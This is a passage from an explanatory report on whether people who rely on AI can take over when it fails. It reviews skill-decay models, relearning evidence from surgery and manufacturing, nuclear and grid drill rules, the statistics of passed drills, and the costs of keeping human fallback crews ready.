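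The result mainly concerns people who had a lot to learn. The best workers became slightly faster with the AI but produced slightly worse conversations, and they followed its suggestions more and more over time. They may have lost skill even though workers as a whole did better during outages than at the start. People who followed the suggestions closely may also have been keener to learn. An unexpected fault in one tool is a much milder test than working without AI for months.

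Even workers who had lost no skill might not be able to handle all the work during an outage. If the company had used the 15% productivity gain to serve the same number of customers with fewer staff, an outage that returned productivity to its original level would leave those staff able to handle only about 87% of the usual problems (1 divided by 1.15). The learning that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found would close some of that gap, but to know whether staff could keep up, the company would have to measure its output during outages and compare it with the number of customers waiting.

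At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered limits on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' output in Italy with that elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

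Their later analysis of more than 36,000 users complicates this result. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on poor suggestions, while experts had known which tasks to hand over. But ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so neither group had been using it long enough to lose much skill.

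The recovery in the first analysis doesn't show that programmers had learned to manage without AI either. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some programmers could have recovered their output by continuing to use ChatGPT. Others could have done so by switching to an AI coding assistant that the ban didn't cover.

The nineteen-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is even weaker evidence of what people could do without AI, because customers had barely begun to use the model and could go back to whatever they had used the week before. No published study appears to have measured how the withdrawal affected their work.

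Losing one model is different from losing all AI, because users can often switch to another model. Switching can still take time, because a firm has to check that the new model does the job well enough, and staff who know how to oversee AI can help with that. As a firm gets better at switching, its staff will have to do the work themselves less often.

Switching is easiest with general-purpose assistants, which people can replace by opening a different website. It would be much harder with a system like the one that controls ENEOS Materials' distillation column. Yokogawa's engineers built it specifically for that column, and no competitor is likely to have an equivalent ready. If the system failed, the company would have to rely on its operators until the engineers could repair or replace it.

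## Can lost competence be rebuilt, or is there a point of no return?

If the operators at ENEOS Materials found that they could no longer run the column by hand, they would have to relearn the job. How hard that is affects where a regulator should set the minimum level of competence for safety. If competence declines smoothly and people can rebuild it about as fast as they lost it, there is no natural minimum, and the regulator has to choose how much decline to accept. But if competence can fall so low that it keeps falling even after people try to recover it, the natural minimum is somewhere above that level.

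### A model in which capability collapses

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim to have found such a threshold. Their model follows human capability, H, and delegation, D, which is the share of tasks people hand to AI. Both run from 0 to 1, and K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. The two equations are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D).

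In the capability equation, α is the speed of learning. People learn faster if they already know something (H + ε), and the small number ε (0.01) lets them start from nothing. Learning slows as they approach mastery (1 − H), and they learn only from work they still do themselves (1 − D). The last term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

In the delegation equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. The δ term represents social pressure to copy others who delegate. Both effects are weak when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

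Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. If K is below 0.80, average capability ends above 0.80. It ends at 0.594 when K is 0.85, at 0.162 when K is 0.90 and at 0.045 when K is 0.95. The fall is steepest near K = 0.85, which they propose as the critical threshold. The threshold varies from about 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the learning and forgetting rates.

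Park and colleagues also simulated a rule that people must do some of their work without AI. With K at 0.90, requiring this for 20% of tasks raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. They describe this as preserving 92% more capability, which is accurate but makes the result look better than it is. The simulated people started at about 0.8, so they still lost more than 60% of their capability. Even a 40% requirement left them at 0.528.

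To connect K to real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI models' scores on four professional benchmarks by the scores of human experts. GPT-4, released in March 2023, averaged 0.86, and GPT-4.1, released two years later, averaged 0.96. If these ratios measured K and the threshold were real, AI would have crossed it more than three years ago. Park and colleagues caution that benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in real work.

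The threshold also depends on how much people delegate at the start. In the baseline, γ and δ are both 0.5, so delegation grows whenever K + D is greater than H. If K is 0.90 and people already delegate a tenth of their work, K + D equals 1, so delegation grows at any capability below the maximum of 1. The simulated people start with about that much delegation. When Park and colleagues instead started the equations at H = 0.95 and D = 0.02, capability stayed near 1 for every K below 1. A regulator therefore couldn't use 0.85 as a limit on AI without knowing how much work people already delegate.

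### Is the collapse irreversible?

Park and colleagues argue that a society that has delegated everything is practically unable to recover. They estimate the recovery timescale at about 1/(αε), which is 2,000 time units with their baseline α of 0.05. They write that after a decade of delegation, a society would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

Their capability equation gives a much shorter time. If D is held at 0 and people start with no capability at all, the time they need to reach H = 0.5 is

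t = ln(102) / (1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α,

or about 92 time units. The figure of 2,000 treats people as if they kept learning at the speed of a complete beginner. In the equation, learning speeds up as people improve, and at first H + ε doubles about every 14 time units.

The paper's supplement gives 2,000 time units for recovery from H = 0 to 0.5 with all AI removed. But a separate analysis in the same paper gives 77.8 time units when ε is 0.01, which matches the equation if people start from H = 0.01. Recovery also isn't much slower than loss. At the baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, people who delegate everything take about 69 time units to fall from H = 0.8 to 0.1, and about 69 to climb back if they then stop delegating.

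In this model, a point of no return appears only when people can change how much they delegate, and dependence lasts because they delegate again. If the share of work they delegate, D, stays fixed at any level below 1, capability moves towards a single value wherever it starts. That value is about 0.85 if they delegate a fifth of their work and 0.41 if they delegate half.

Suppose the AI disappears for 100 time units, during which human capability (H) climbs from zero to about 0.6, and then returns with its own capability (K) at 0.90. Because the AI is still better than the people, they start delegating again and forget what they relearned. To be likely to keep doing the work themselves, they would have needed about 150 time units of practice, enough for H to reach 0.95.

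Under the delegation equation, people who have delegated everything keep delegating even when K is 0 and the AI can do nothing, because everyone else does. In a real withdrawal there is no system left to delegate to, so people have to practise. The model therefore gives little reason to think that they couldn't relearn the work, and better reason to expect that they would stop practising once the AI came back.

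Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, puts the point of no return in the learning process itself. The model tracks adaptive capacity, z, which is roughly the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems:

dz/dt = ηsz^p(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

Here s is how much people diagnose problems and experiment for themselves, and η and ρ set the speeds of growth and decay. The exponent p (Battu writes it as γ) sets how much existing capacity helps people build more. Battu assumes that p is greater than 1, because people rebuilding a weak skill often lack mentors, established routines and basic knowledge. If p is above 1, decay outpaces learning once capacity drops below a critical level, and capacity keeps falling even after AI use returns to its original level. If p is below 1, recovery is smooth. Park and colleagues' capability equation in effect has p = 1, so it has no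 critical level of its own.

Even in Battu's model, the critical level depends on effort. With Battu's illustrative values (η = 4, ρ = 1, p = 2), it is about 0.21 when s is 0.6 and about 0.05 when s is 0.85, and it disappears when s is 1. Removing the AI may not be enough, so Battu recommends apprenticeships, protected practice and deliberate retraining.

### How well do the data support the threshold?

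Park and colleagues fitted their model to results from education, medicine, navigation and aviation, estimating one forgetting rate from one number in each field. A curve with one adjustable rate can pass through any single point, so the fit isn't evidence for the model. They acknowledge this, but argue that it still matters that the same equations can describe such different fields.

Some of those numbers don't measure a loss of skill. Park and colleagues read a finding that 38% of pilots failed basic tests of awareness as a 38% fall in average capability. Suppose pilots' scores were evenly spread between 70 and 100, with a pass mark of 70. If every pilot then lost 11.4 points, 38% would fail, but the average score would drop by only 13%. For navigation, they turned a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory into a decline of about 30%, although a correlation doesn't measure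 how far anything fell. They also treated the exam gap among students who used a chatbot as forgetting, when those students had learned less in the first place. Finally, they attributed the whole fall in Polish doctors' detection rates to lost skill.

Park and colleagues' largest test uses 102 average mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, covering 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They used each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and their model accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores. But pupils with internet access don't necessarily delegate their mathematics, and some go online to practise it. Other changes in schools over those two decades could also have affected the scores, as Park and colleagues accept.

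Simple exponential decline, with a separate starting level for each country, fits slightly better (96.1%). Park and colleagues prefer their own model because it has three parameters instead of 16. However, their model also needs a starting value for each country, and the count of three seems to exclude those values.

More importantly, the school test uses only the capability equation. Park and colleagues supplied D from the internet data, so the test used neither K nor the delegation equation, and even a perfect fit would not be evidence for a threshold in K. They acknowledge that current evidence supports the model's rates of decay but not its threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

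The school data give a much lower learning rate, 0.013, apparently per year. At that rate, recovering from nothing to H = 0.5 would take about 350 years. But the forgetting rate is also very low, at 0.004, so a decade of complete delegation would remove only about 4% of capability, which an average population could regain in about eight years.

### People who once had the skill

Experiments on surgical skills provide more direct evidence on relearning. In Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, 25 medical students returned a year after an eight-hour course. They had to close a slit in a 6 mm wide silicone tube with 12 stitches under magnification. None had done more than an hour of such stitching since the course.

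The median time had risen from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes and the median number of errors from 42 to 56. Even so, the students had kept about 76% of the speed they had gained from the course and 68% of the reduction in errors. After resting for about five minutes, they tried again and were as fast as they had been just after training, though the quality of their work was still lower.

The students had also warmed up with six stitches before the original test but not before the one a year later, so some of the apparent loss may have come from the lack of warm-up. Schildt and colleagues point out that the task may have been fairly easy, and that people might not regain a harder skill so quickly.

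Other surgical studies suggest that relearning is usually quicker than learning, but the skills gained in a short course can be lost almost completely. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (De Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies. In one, Kahol and colleagues (2010) found that ten junior doctors needed significantly fewer practice sessions to regain a skill than to acquire it. But Maagaard and colleagues (2011) found that nine trainees who had practised a simulated operation were back at their pre-training level after 18 months without surgery.

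Refreshers seem to make a large difference. Kraemer and colleagues (2024) taught 46 US Navy medical corpsmen to open an emergency airway through the neck. Only 32% of those tested after six months met the standard, and only 14% of those tested after a year did. Those tested after two years had had one refresher session, and 60% of them met the standard.

Experienced surgeons should lose less skill, but they can still struggle when they return. In a survey of 232 British eye surgeons who had been away from operating for at least eight weeks, 29% reported difficulties when they resumed cataract surgery. Only 12% had a formal plan for returning.

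These results make a point of no return unlikely for an operator who ran a column by hand for years. A few practice runs might restore much of the skill. But the operator needs somewhere safe to make mistakes, and if they must take over a function within half an hour, they have no time to relearn anything once the AI is unavailable.

### Teams that have broken up

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its former staff have forgotten it. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, the direct labour needed per plane had dropped to 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first took, but it then rose to a second peak with the 181st plane in 1980.

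Lockheed laid off workers when production slumped in the 1970s. When it needed more people again, it often couldn't get the same ones back. Its union contract also let senior workers claim better jobs as they opened up, so filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

Benkard modelled Lockheed's experience as a stock that grew with each plane and shrank every month. In the best-fitting version, 96% of the stock survived each month, so about 61% was left after a year. Combined with Benkard's estimates of how much experience reduced labour, this implies that a year without production would have raised the labour needed for the next plane by about 40%. In this model, each new plane adds the same amount of experience however little is left, so a firm can always rebuild. But Benkard assumed that rule, so the model's good fit doesn't rule out a point of no return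 for a workforce that has almost disappeared.

The economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski think that organisational forgetting matters much less than Benkard suggests. Clement (2011) reports in *Is forgetting a problem?* that they examined costs at Lockheed and at McDonnell Douglas, where Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked. Costs rose only slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. After accounting for strikes and parts shortages, the economists found a much smaller role for forgetting. However, they had no direct data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Managers and supervisors also kept working on the production line during strikes, so a strike is a poor test of what happens when a team breaks up permanently.

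The American effort to remake Fogbank, an essential material in the W76 nuclear warhead, is closer to that case. The United States produced Fogbank in the 1980s. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the government had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

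The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, recognised the problem in 2000. It planned to build a new factory early, test the process in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, and NNSA didn't use the pilot plant as planned and put off work on the substitute until late in the programme. It spent $69 million dealing with production problems and finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

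People have drawn opposite lessons from this. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO's findings show terrible management, not a lack of expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* makes a similar argument and cites an article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". But GAO also states plainly that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make the material. GAO doesn't separate the delay caused by lost knowledge from the delay caused by bad management.

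NNSA did recover the ability, despite having few records, few experts and no working factory. But it had years of warning, and the Navy had the old warheads in the meantime. For another weapon, the B61 bomb, NNSA took a scarce material from dismantled bombs instead of making it. A stock of finished goods can give an organisation time to relearn how to make them, but a power company has no comparable stock of electricity to use while its crews learn to run the grid.

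### People who never learned

Faster relearning doesn't help people who never had the skill. They need the full training, and someone has to provide it. The Finnish accountant who had never learned the job by hand could at least turn to colleagues and consultants. If everyone in a profession had trained with AI from the beginning, there might be no one to turn to.

Experts from a neighbouring field could fill only part of the gap. Benkard estimated that about 70% of production tasks overlapped between two versions of the same airliner. De Andres Crespo and colleagues describe an experiment in which six consultant lower-limb surgeons learned a shoulder repair on a simulator. Six months later, they had kept no significant part of the improvement.

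Battu's assumption that skill is hard to build from a very low level is most plausible for a profession in this position. Park and colleagues use ε for the remaining capacity to relearn, and recommend protecting it through training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. In their analysis, lowering ε from 0.25 to 0.01 seriously delays recovery, from 28 time units to 77.8, but does not prevent it.

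No study here followed a profession that had to relearn its work after a generation without it. The first people to run distillation columns learned without a teacher, so a later generation could presumably do the same. But they would have to repeat some of the early mistakes, possibly on larger plants and with customers who depend on the output.

A plant may come closest to a point of no return when the last person who can teach the work retires. Managers can anticipate this. If a new operator needs four years of training and the last qualified instructor retires in three, the plant is already a year late in hiring a trainee.

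## Do manual-reversion drills show that people could take over?

Few organisations could count on having time to relearn a job after losing their AI, so they need to know in advance whether their staff can still do it. The obvious way to find out is a drill in which people do the work with the automation off. But a drill can be meant to maintain a skill or to test whether people still have it, and a drill that suits one purpose can be poor for the other.

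Knowing what is coming, getting advice and retrying after a mistake all help staff when they practise, but a test of whether they could take over now should allow none of these. In Kluge and colleagues' start-up experiment, the unpractised students had roughly caught up by their third attempt, so a plant that recorded only third attempts would miss a weak first one. Practising the week before an annual test would also make staff look better prepared than they might be if the AI failed eleven months after their last practice.

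### Nuclear operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires reactor operators to work regularly, keep training and pass tests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, operators at power reactors keep their licence active by working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours on shift, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume their duties.

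The standard training programme runs for up to two years and then starts again. Every year, operators practise starting and shutting down the reactor, controlling the feedwater by hand, and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years, they also practise responding to the failure of an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can do much of this on a simulator, and the NRC may approve a differently designed programme.

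Operators take a written exam every two years and an operating test every year. The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), a manual for its inspectors, describes what the operating test should contain. Each operator does at least five job tasks, and in at least two of them the normal method fails and the operator has to use another. Each operator also takes part in at least two simulator scenarios, each with at least five malfunctions.

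Crews take the test in different weeks, so earlier crews could tell later ones what to expect. To prevent this, employers must repeat fewer than half of the tasks and scenario events from one week to the next, and keep operators who have finished away from those who haven't. An operator who helped to write a test item can't take a test that includes it. If more than 20% of the operators or crews at a site fail, the NRC records a performance deficiency, though usually not a breach of the rules.

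Employers now run these tests. The NRC used to run them, and NRC (1990) found deficiencies in 10 of the 79 programmes it had evaluated. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* (1995), operators and employers' examiners then improved so much that the agency was largely duplicating the employers' work, so it stopped giving the exams routinely. Its inspectors now watch part of a test at each site every two years and check whether they agree with the employer's marks. This check is important because employers have an interest in their operators passing.

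Nuclear plant operators rarely fail critical tasks in simulator exams. In *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure*, Gore, Dukelow and colleagues examined 4,071 such tasks from exams run by the NRC and found that operators had failed 45, or 1.1%. A standard method for estimating human error predicted about twice as many failures on average. But the researchers did not study whether operators perform as well in real accidents, and they warn against drawing any direct inference about that.

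An older comparison suggests the difference between simulator and plant response times could be large. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) describes experiments that timed operators from the first sign of trouble to their first correct action. Experienced operators of one reactor type responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in recorded plant events. For less experienced operators of another reactor type, simulator times were at least as long as typical plant times, and a later analysis found simulator and plant times more comparable when the records came from the plant that the simulator copied.

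Krois and Haas call these results suggestive rather than conclusive. Usable records were scarce, and plant staff often wrote down times afterwards, rounded to the nearest minute. Still, operators in a training simulator expect an emergency, so they are likely to notice it sooner than operators working through an uneventful night.

### Can recent work stand in for a test?

The NRC's rule on shifts is a *recency-of-practice* standard, which requires people to have done a job recently but doesn't measure how well they did it. Health regulators use similar standards. They are cheaper than tests, and they work if hours on the job reliably maintain the relevant skills.

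In *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, Main and Anderson (2023) looked for evidence on how to set such standards. They found 12 relevant studies, of moderate or low quality, and no consensus on how long someone can be away from practice before needing a new assessment. The only objective support they found for a minimum amount of practice was an unpublished 1994 study, in which Texas nurses who returned after more than four years away were more likely to make errors that led to disciplinary action.

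Main and Anderson also cite an earlier study of 62 American doctors who wanted to return to practice. An assessment found that 15 were ready with little or no further education, 43 needed a structured course and four needed to go back to residency. Doctors who had been away longer tended to do worse, but a rule based only on time away would have held back some who were ready or let through some who weren't.

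Another weakness of using hours at work to measure fallback competence is that an operator at a plant run by AI could meet any minimum number of shifts by watching the screens, just as airline pilots can build up flying hours on autopilot. A useful recency standard would have to count hours worked without the AI.

### Power grids, hospitals and ships

After a widespread blackout, most power stations can't restart without electricity from the grid. Grid companies rely on *blackstart* generators, which can start on their own and send power to the next station. *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, a NERC reliability standard for the North American grid, sets out how companies must prepare. A companion rule, *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3*, requires each regional coordinator to run two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year. The table shows how the main requirements differ.

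| What the rules cover | How often | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operators | Every year | Restoration training |
| Grid and generator companies | When the regional coordinator asks | Taking part in its drills |
| Field crews with unusual restoration tasks | Every two years | At least two hours of training |
| Blackstart generators | At least every three years | Starting without the grid and showing that they can supply it |
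| The restoration plan | At least every five years | Analysis, simulation or testing to show that it would work |

The standard sets performance requirements for generators, but it mainly requires staff to attend training and drills. A company can prove compliance with training records and evidence that it took part in the drills. There is no pass mark for staff, such as restoring a substation within an hour. A company can also verify its plan by analysing actual events, but that check covers generators, voltages and electrical loads rather than people's skill.

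Regulators can learn more by watching drills than from a list of participants. When the federal energy regulator (FERC) and NERC reviewed restoration plans, their team observed several training exercises and asked companies about recent drills (FERC and NERC, 2016). This evidence still doesn't measure how the same people would do in a real blackout.

American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must generally hold two emergency exercises a year. They can choose to simulate a flood or a mass-casualty incident, so a hospital can comply even if its exercises never require staff to work without electronic records. Even an exercise with paper charts is weak evidence that staff could take over if the hospital records only that it took place. The hospital would learn more by measuring how many patients got the right drug on time, how often staff missed an allergy, and how long they took to enter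 the paper notes into the computer.

By the mid-2000s, the US Navy had largely stopped teaching new officers celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The Naval Academy brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could interfere with GPS. Classroom teaching addresses never-skilling, but an officer who learned the method there may not be able to use it at sea ten years later. To find out, the Navy would have to make officers navigate for several days without GPS and compare the positions they calculated with the true ones.

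### What makes a drill informative

The less warning staff have, the more a drill resembles the real event. Managers can announce that a drill will happen in the next three months and tell only a few people responsible for safety the date. The drill should use whoever is on shift, including the night crew and contractors, because a drill run with only the best operators doesn't show whether the rest of the staff could take over.

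The workload has to be realistic too. A crew that handles one fault in a quiet plant has not shown that it could handle the same fault while alarms arrive unsorted and staff in neighbouring units keep calling. The organisers also have to remove everything a real withdrawal would remove. In a plant, that could include the AI's forecasts, a dashboard that depends on them and the general-purpose assistants on people's phones. If any of these stays on, the drill may show only that people can work with less AI.

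Short drills hide problems that grow over time. Suppose a hospital receives 100 orders an hour and its staff can process 80 on paper. After a one-hour drill they are 20 orders behind, which looks manageable. After 72 hours they would be 1,440 behind, even if tiredness never slowed them down. The nuclear operating test is of little help here because the NRC tells inspectors that a single job task lasting more than 45 minutes is probably too hard. Shorter tasks can show whether an operator can act quickly and correctly, but they are a poor test of endurance. The forum proposal's 72-hour requirement would test endurance better if the drill runs for the full 72 hours.

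### Live tests and simulators

A live drill on a working plant can cause the accident it is meant to prepare for. If the operators have lost the skill, switching off the AI leaves them in charge of a dangerous process. Airlines face the same risk when pilots practise with passengers on board, and no grid company would black out a city to test how fast its crews could restore power. The nuclear rules avoid this problem by letting operators describe their actions instead of moving the controls when an emergency exercise uses the real control panel. This tests whether they know the procedure, but not whether they could carry it out in time.

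Simulators let people make mistakes safely and practise rare emergencies as often as necessary. But a crew in a simulator knows that nobody will get hurt. The simulated plant also contains only the faults that someone thought to program, as Bainbridge pointed out. A control-room simulator won't reveal that a valve in the yard has seized or that the relief crew can't get through the snow. NRC inspectors do at least check that simulators behave like the plants they copy.

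Limited live tests can correct the simulators. Power Magazine reports that some utilities went beyond starting their blackstart generators and tested whether these could power the next generating unit. NERC said the utilities used the results to improve their restoration plans, computer models and drills. A chemical plant could similarly let a crew run one unit by hand during a calm period, with the emergency shutdown system armed and qualified staff ready to intervene. A ship's officers could navigate by the stars while a second team watched the GPS and spoke up only if the ship was heading for danger.

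Observing operators at work provides some live evidence without a special drill. NRC inspectors do this in the actual control room four times a year at most sites, preferably during demanding work such as a start-up or after an unexpected shutdown. The advice-only period that the forum proposal requires after an outage would provide similar evidence if the plant recorded the operators' decisions before showing them the AI's advice.

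### How much do passed drills prove?

Suppose a crew has passed every drill it has taken. Assume that the drills were equally hard and that the result of one didn't affect the next. If p is the crew's probability of failing a drill, then its probability of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

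(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Drills passed without a failure | Highest compatible failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Three drills without a failure therefore can't rule out a crew that would fail nearly two-thirds of the time. Such a crew isn't necessarily likely, and an inspector who knows that the crew's members ran the plant by hand for 20 years can reasonably expect better, but little of that confidence comes from the drills themselves.

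A company that held one drill every quarter would need almost 15 years to complete 59, and by then much of the crew would have left. If each drill lasted 72 hours, all 59 would take 177 days. A single failure would raise the number needed from 59 to 93.

Pooling drill results from several crews can show that the average failure probability is low, but not that every crew is reliable. If 20 crews each pass three drills, the company has 60 passes and no failures, enough to show that the average failure probability is below 5%. But a crew with a 30% chance of failing each drill would still pass all three about a third of the time.

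Gore and colleagues analysed 4,071 exam tasks, enough to estimate the average failure rate in the exams quite precisely, but the 45 failures were too few to compare many kinds of task. A larger sample also cannot correct for a difference between exams and emergencies. If operators do better in simulators because they are expecting trouble, another 4,000 simulator tasks would only give a more precise estimate of a failure rate that is too low for real emergencies.

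A low failure rate per task can also add up. Suppose a takeover requires 20 tasks, each with a 1.1% chance of failure, and fails if any one of them does. If the failures are independent, the takeover fails about 20% of the time. Crew members who catch each other's mistakes would lower that figure, but Gore and colleagues had data only on individuals and couldn't measure by how much.

### Measuring more than pass or fail

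An examiner can learn more from a few drills by recording how close the crew came to failing. For example, a plant might allow 30 minutes for takeover. One crew takes 12, 13 and 14 minutes in three drills, and another takes 27, 28 and 29. Both crews pass every drill, but a five-minute delay would have made the second crew fail all three.

In the experiments that Krois and Haas describe, response times fit a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. If takeover times do too, the first crew has an estimated chance of about 0.6% of taking more than 30 minutes in its next drill, and the second about 12%. These estimates assume that the next drill will be like the last three, and three times are too few to show whether takeover times are lognormal. The estimates also don't cover other kinds of failure, such as a crew being unable to find the key to the manual controls.

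Measurements can also show where a crew is weak. In later experiments, nuclear researchers recorded whether operators began each task, how many steps they performed correctly, whether they stayed within the limits, whether they succeeded and how long they took. They also measured how long safety-related conditions, such as the reactor's cooling margin, stayed outside the desired range. A crew that finishes on time but repeatedly exceeds a limit needs different training from one that starts too late. The measurements missed some of the work, because an observer can't always tell whether an operator has checked a display.

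### Passing every drill and failing anyway

Drills can be comparable and statistically independent and still test the wrong people. A plant with five crews might always drill the one with the most experienced operators, and that crew might pass all 59 drills. If the other four crews would each fail half the time, and the AI is equally likely to stop during any crew's shift, the chance that the crew on duty fails when the AI stops is about 40%.

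A team can also get better at the drill without becoming better prepared for a real failure. Main and Anderson cite a study of 27 trainee surgeons, some of whom took regular tests of basic skills during years spent on research. Those who took the tests made fewer errors in following set procedures than the others, but they were no better at choosing their approach to an operation. When Casner and colleagues gave airline pilots unfamiliar faults, those who had practised for puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. If the drill always begins with a clean shutdown of the AI, the team may never learn to handle an AI that is still running and giving bad advice.

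Reserves can look adequate at each site but be too small for all of them together. Suppose a company's two plants both pass their drills with help from the same four retired operators. If the plants use the same AI model and its developer withdraws it, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026, both plants will need those four people at once. The company would discover this only by drilling both plants at the same time. It could also test how much each plant relies on its veterans by drawing crews at random from the whole roster and sometimes sending the most experienced operator home before a drill.

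## What does it cost to keep people ready, and who would pay?

Practice and drills cost money every year, even if the AI never stops. A company that maintains shadow capacity pays for its operators' practice hours, instructors and a simulator. It may need extra staff to relieve the first crew. It also has to maintain manual valves and switches that it rarely uses. Live drills need organisers and observers, and if people run the unit less well than the AI, the company loses output while the AI is off.

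### A worked example

No published study appears to have added up these costs for a plant that AI controls, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a chemical unit earns $1.1 million a day with the AI and $1 million a day when a practised crew runs it by hand. Its 40 operators earn $100,000 a year each and spend 10% of their time practising manual work on a simulator, which costs $400,000 a year in wages. Twice a year, the plant switches the AI off for 72 hours, and each drill reduces earnings by $300,000. Practice and drills together cost $1 million a year, equal to a quarter of the operators' wages.

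Now suppose the AI is unavailable for 20 days. A crew that could not run the unit would have to leave it shut, while a practised crew would earn $20 million. If C is the yearly cost of readiness, S is what it saves in a withdrawal and p is the probability of a withdrawal in any one year, readiness pays for itself when

pS > C, or p > C/S.

In this example C/S is 5%, so the company breaks even if it loses the AI about once every 20 years. Nobody knows the real probability. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, so such losses do happen, but a single case is little evidence of how often.

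The example leaves out spare staff, who could easily be the largest cost. If ten people are enough to watch the AI, keeping the other 30 costs another $3 million a year and raises the break-even probability to 20%. Companies often automate to cut labour costs, and keeping everyone on would give up much of that saving.

The $20 million figure also holds only if the crew would certainly fail to take over without practice and certainly succeed with it. If practice instead raises their chance of success from 40% to 90%, it saves an average of $10 million per withdrawal, and the company breaks even when the chance of a withdrawal is 10%. Practising for a tenth of the time may not help even that much. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people who did 20% of their tasks without AI still lost most of their capability.

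Readiness is a much worse investment if the AI far outperforms people, because practice costs more and the manual service is worth less to the company. Suppose a practised crew could earn only $500,000 a day. Each drill would then lose $1.8 million, readiness would cost $4 million a year, and 20 days of manual operation would bring in only $10 million. The company would break even if the yearly probability of needing the crew were 40%.

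But hospitals and other customers might also lose money without the product. If they would lose a further $80 million, a crew that prevented both their losses and the company's would save $100 million in all. At the original cost of $1 million a year, keeping the crew ready would be worth paying for even if the chance of needing it were just 1% a year.

### Why a firm might keep too little

In the original example, with a withdrawal probability of 2%, readiness would save the company an average of $400,000 a year, which is less than the $1 million it costs. The expected saving rises to $2 million when customers' losses are included. A careful, self-interested company would therefore drop a programme worth twice its cost to the company and its customers combined. To keep the programme going, somebody would have to require it or contribute at least $600,000 a year.

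Some companies would also neglect a programme that was in their own interest. If the yearly probability of a withdrawal is 5%, a manager who stays five years has a 77% chance of leaving before one happens. The manager could cut the programme, report a saving of $1 million in the first year and probably never have to explain the decision. A company that might go bankrupt has a further reason to economise, because its owners can't lose more than they have invested.

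Competition adds pressure to cut readiness, as Kulveit and colleagues argue about human oversight in general, but the amount of pressure depends on the business. The unit in the example earns about $400 million a year, so a rival that spent nothing on readiness could undercut it by only about 0.25%. A contact centre is more exposed because, if AI answers 80% of the calls, a firm that kept enough people to answer all of them would employ five times as many as a rival that kept only enough to answer the rest.

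Firms have their own reasons to keep a reserve. Most of Norsk Hydro's losses in the first week after its ransomware attack came from its own lost sales and profits. Operators who can run a unit themselves may be better at spotting the AI's bad advice, and they give the company some bargaining power if the AI's supplier raises its price. Customers can also demand evidence of a fallback before signing a contract.

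Swedish shops offer a partial test of whether such reasons are enough, because grocers had no specific duty to accept cash until July 2026. Cash is a fallback for card and phone payments, which need electricity and working networks. The Swedish government's *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), a bill on keeping cash usable, cites a 2024 trade survey in which 97% of grocers accepted cash. In a survey by the central bank, businesses said customer demand was their most important reason for taking cash, though many also wanted to be prepared for crisis or war.

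The central bank's survey found that only 71% of retailers, restaurants and hairdressers took cash. Of those that didn't, just over 40% had stopped within the past five years, mainly because of the security risk, the time it took and the difficulty of depositing the takings. Businesses seem willing to keep a fallback that their customers use every day, but many drop it when it becomes a nuisance. Customers give a chemical plant little reason to keep a human fallback, because hardly any of them care whether people or software set the valves day to day.

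### Paying power plants to be available

Electricity grids have a similar problem with power stations that they need on only a few very cold or hot days. Such a station may sell too little electricity to cover its costs. In a *capacity market*, the grid operator also pays owners for promising to keep their stations available.

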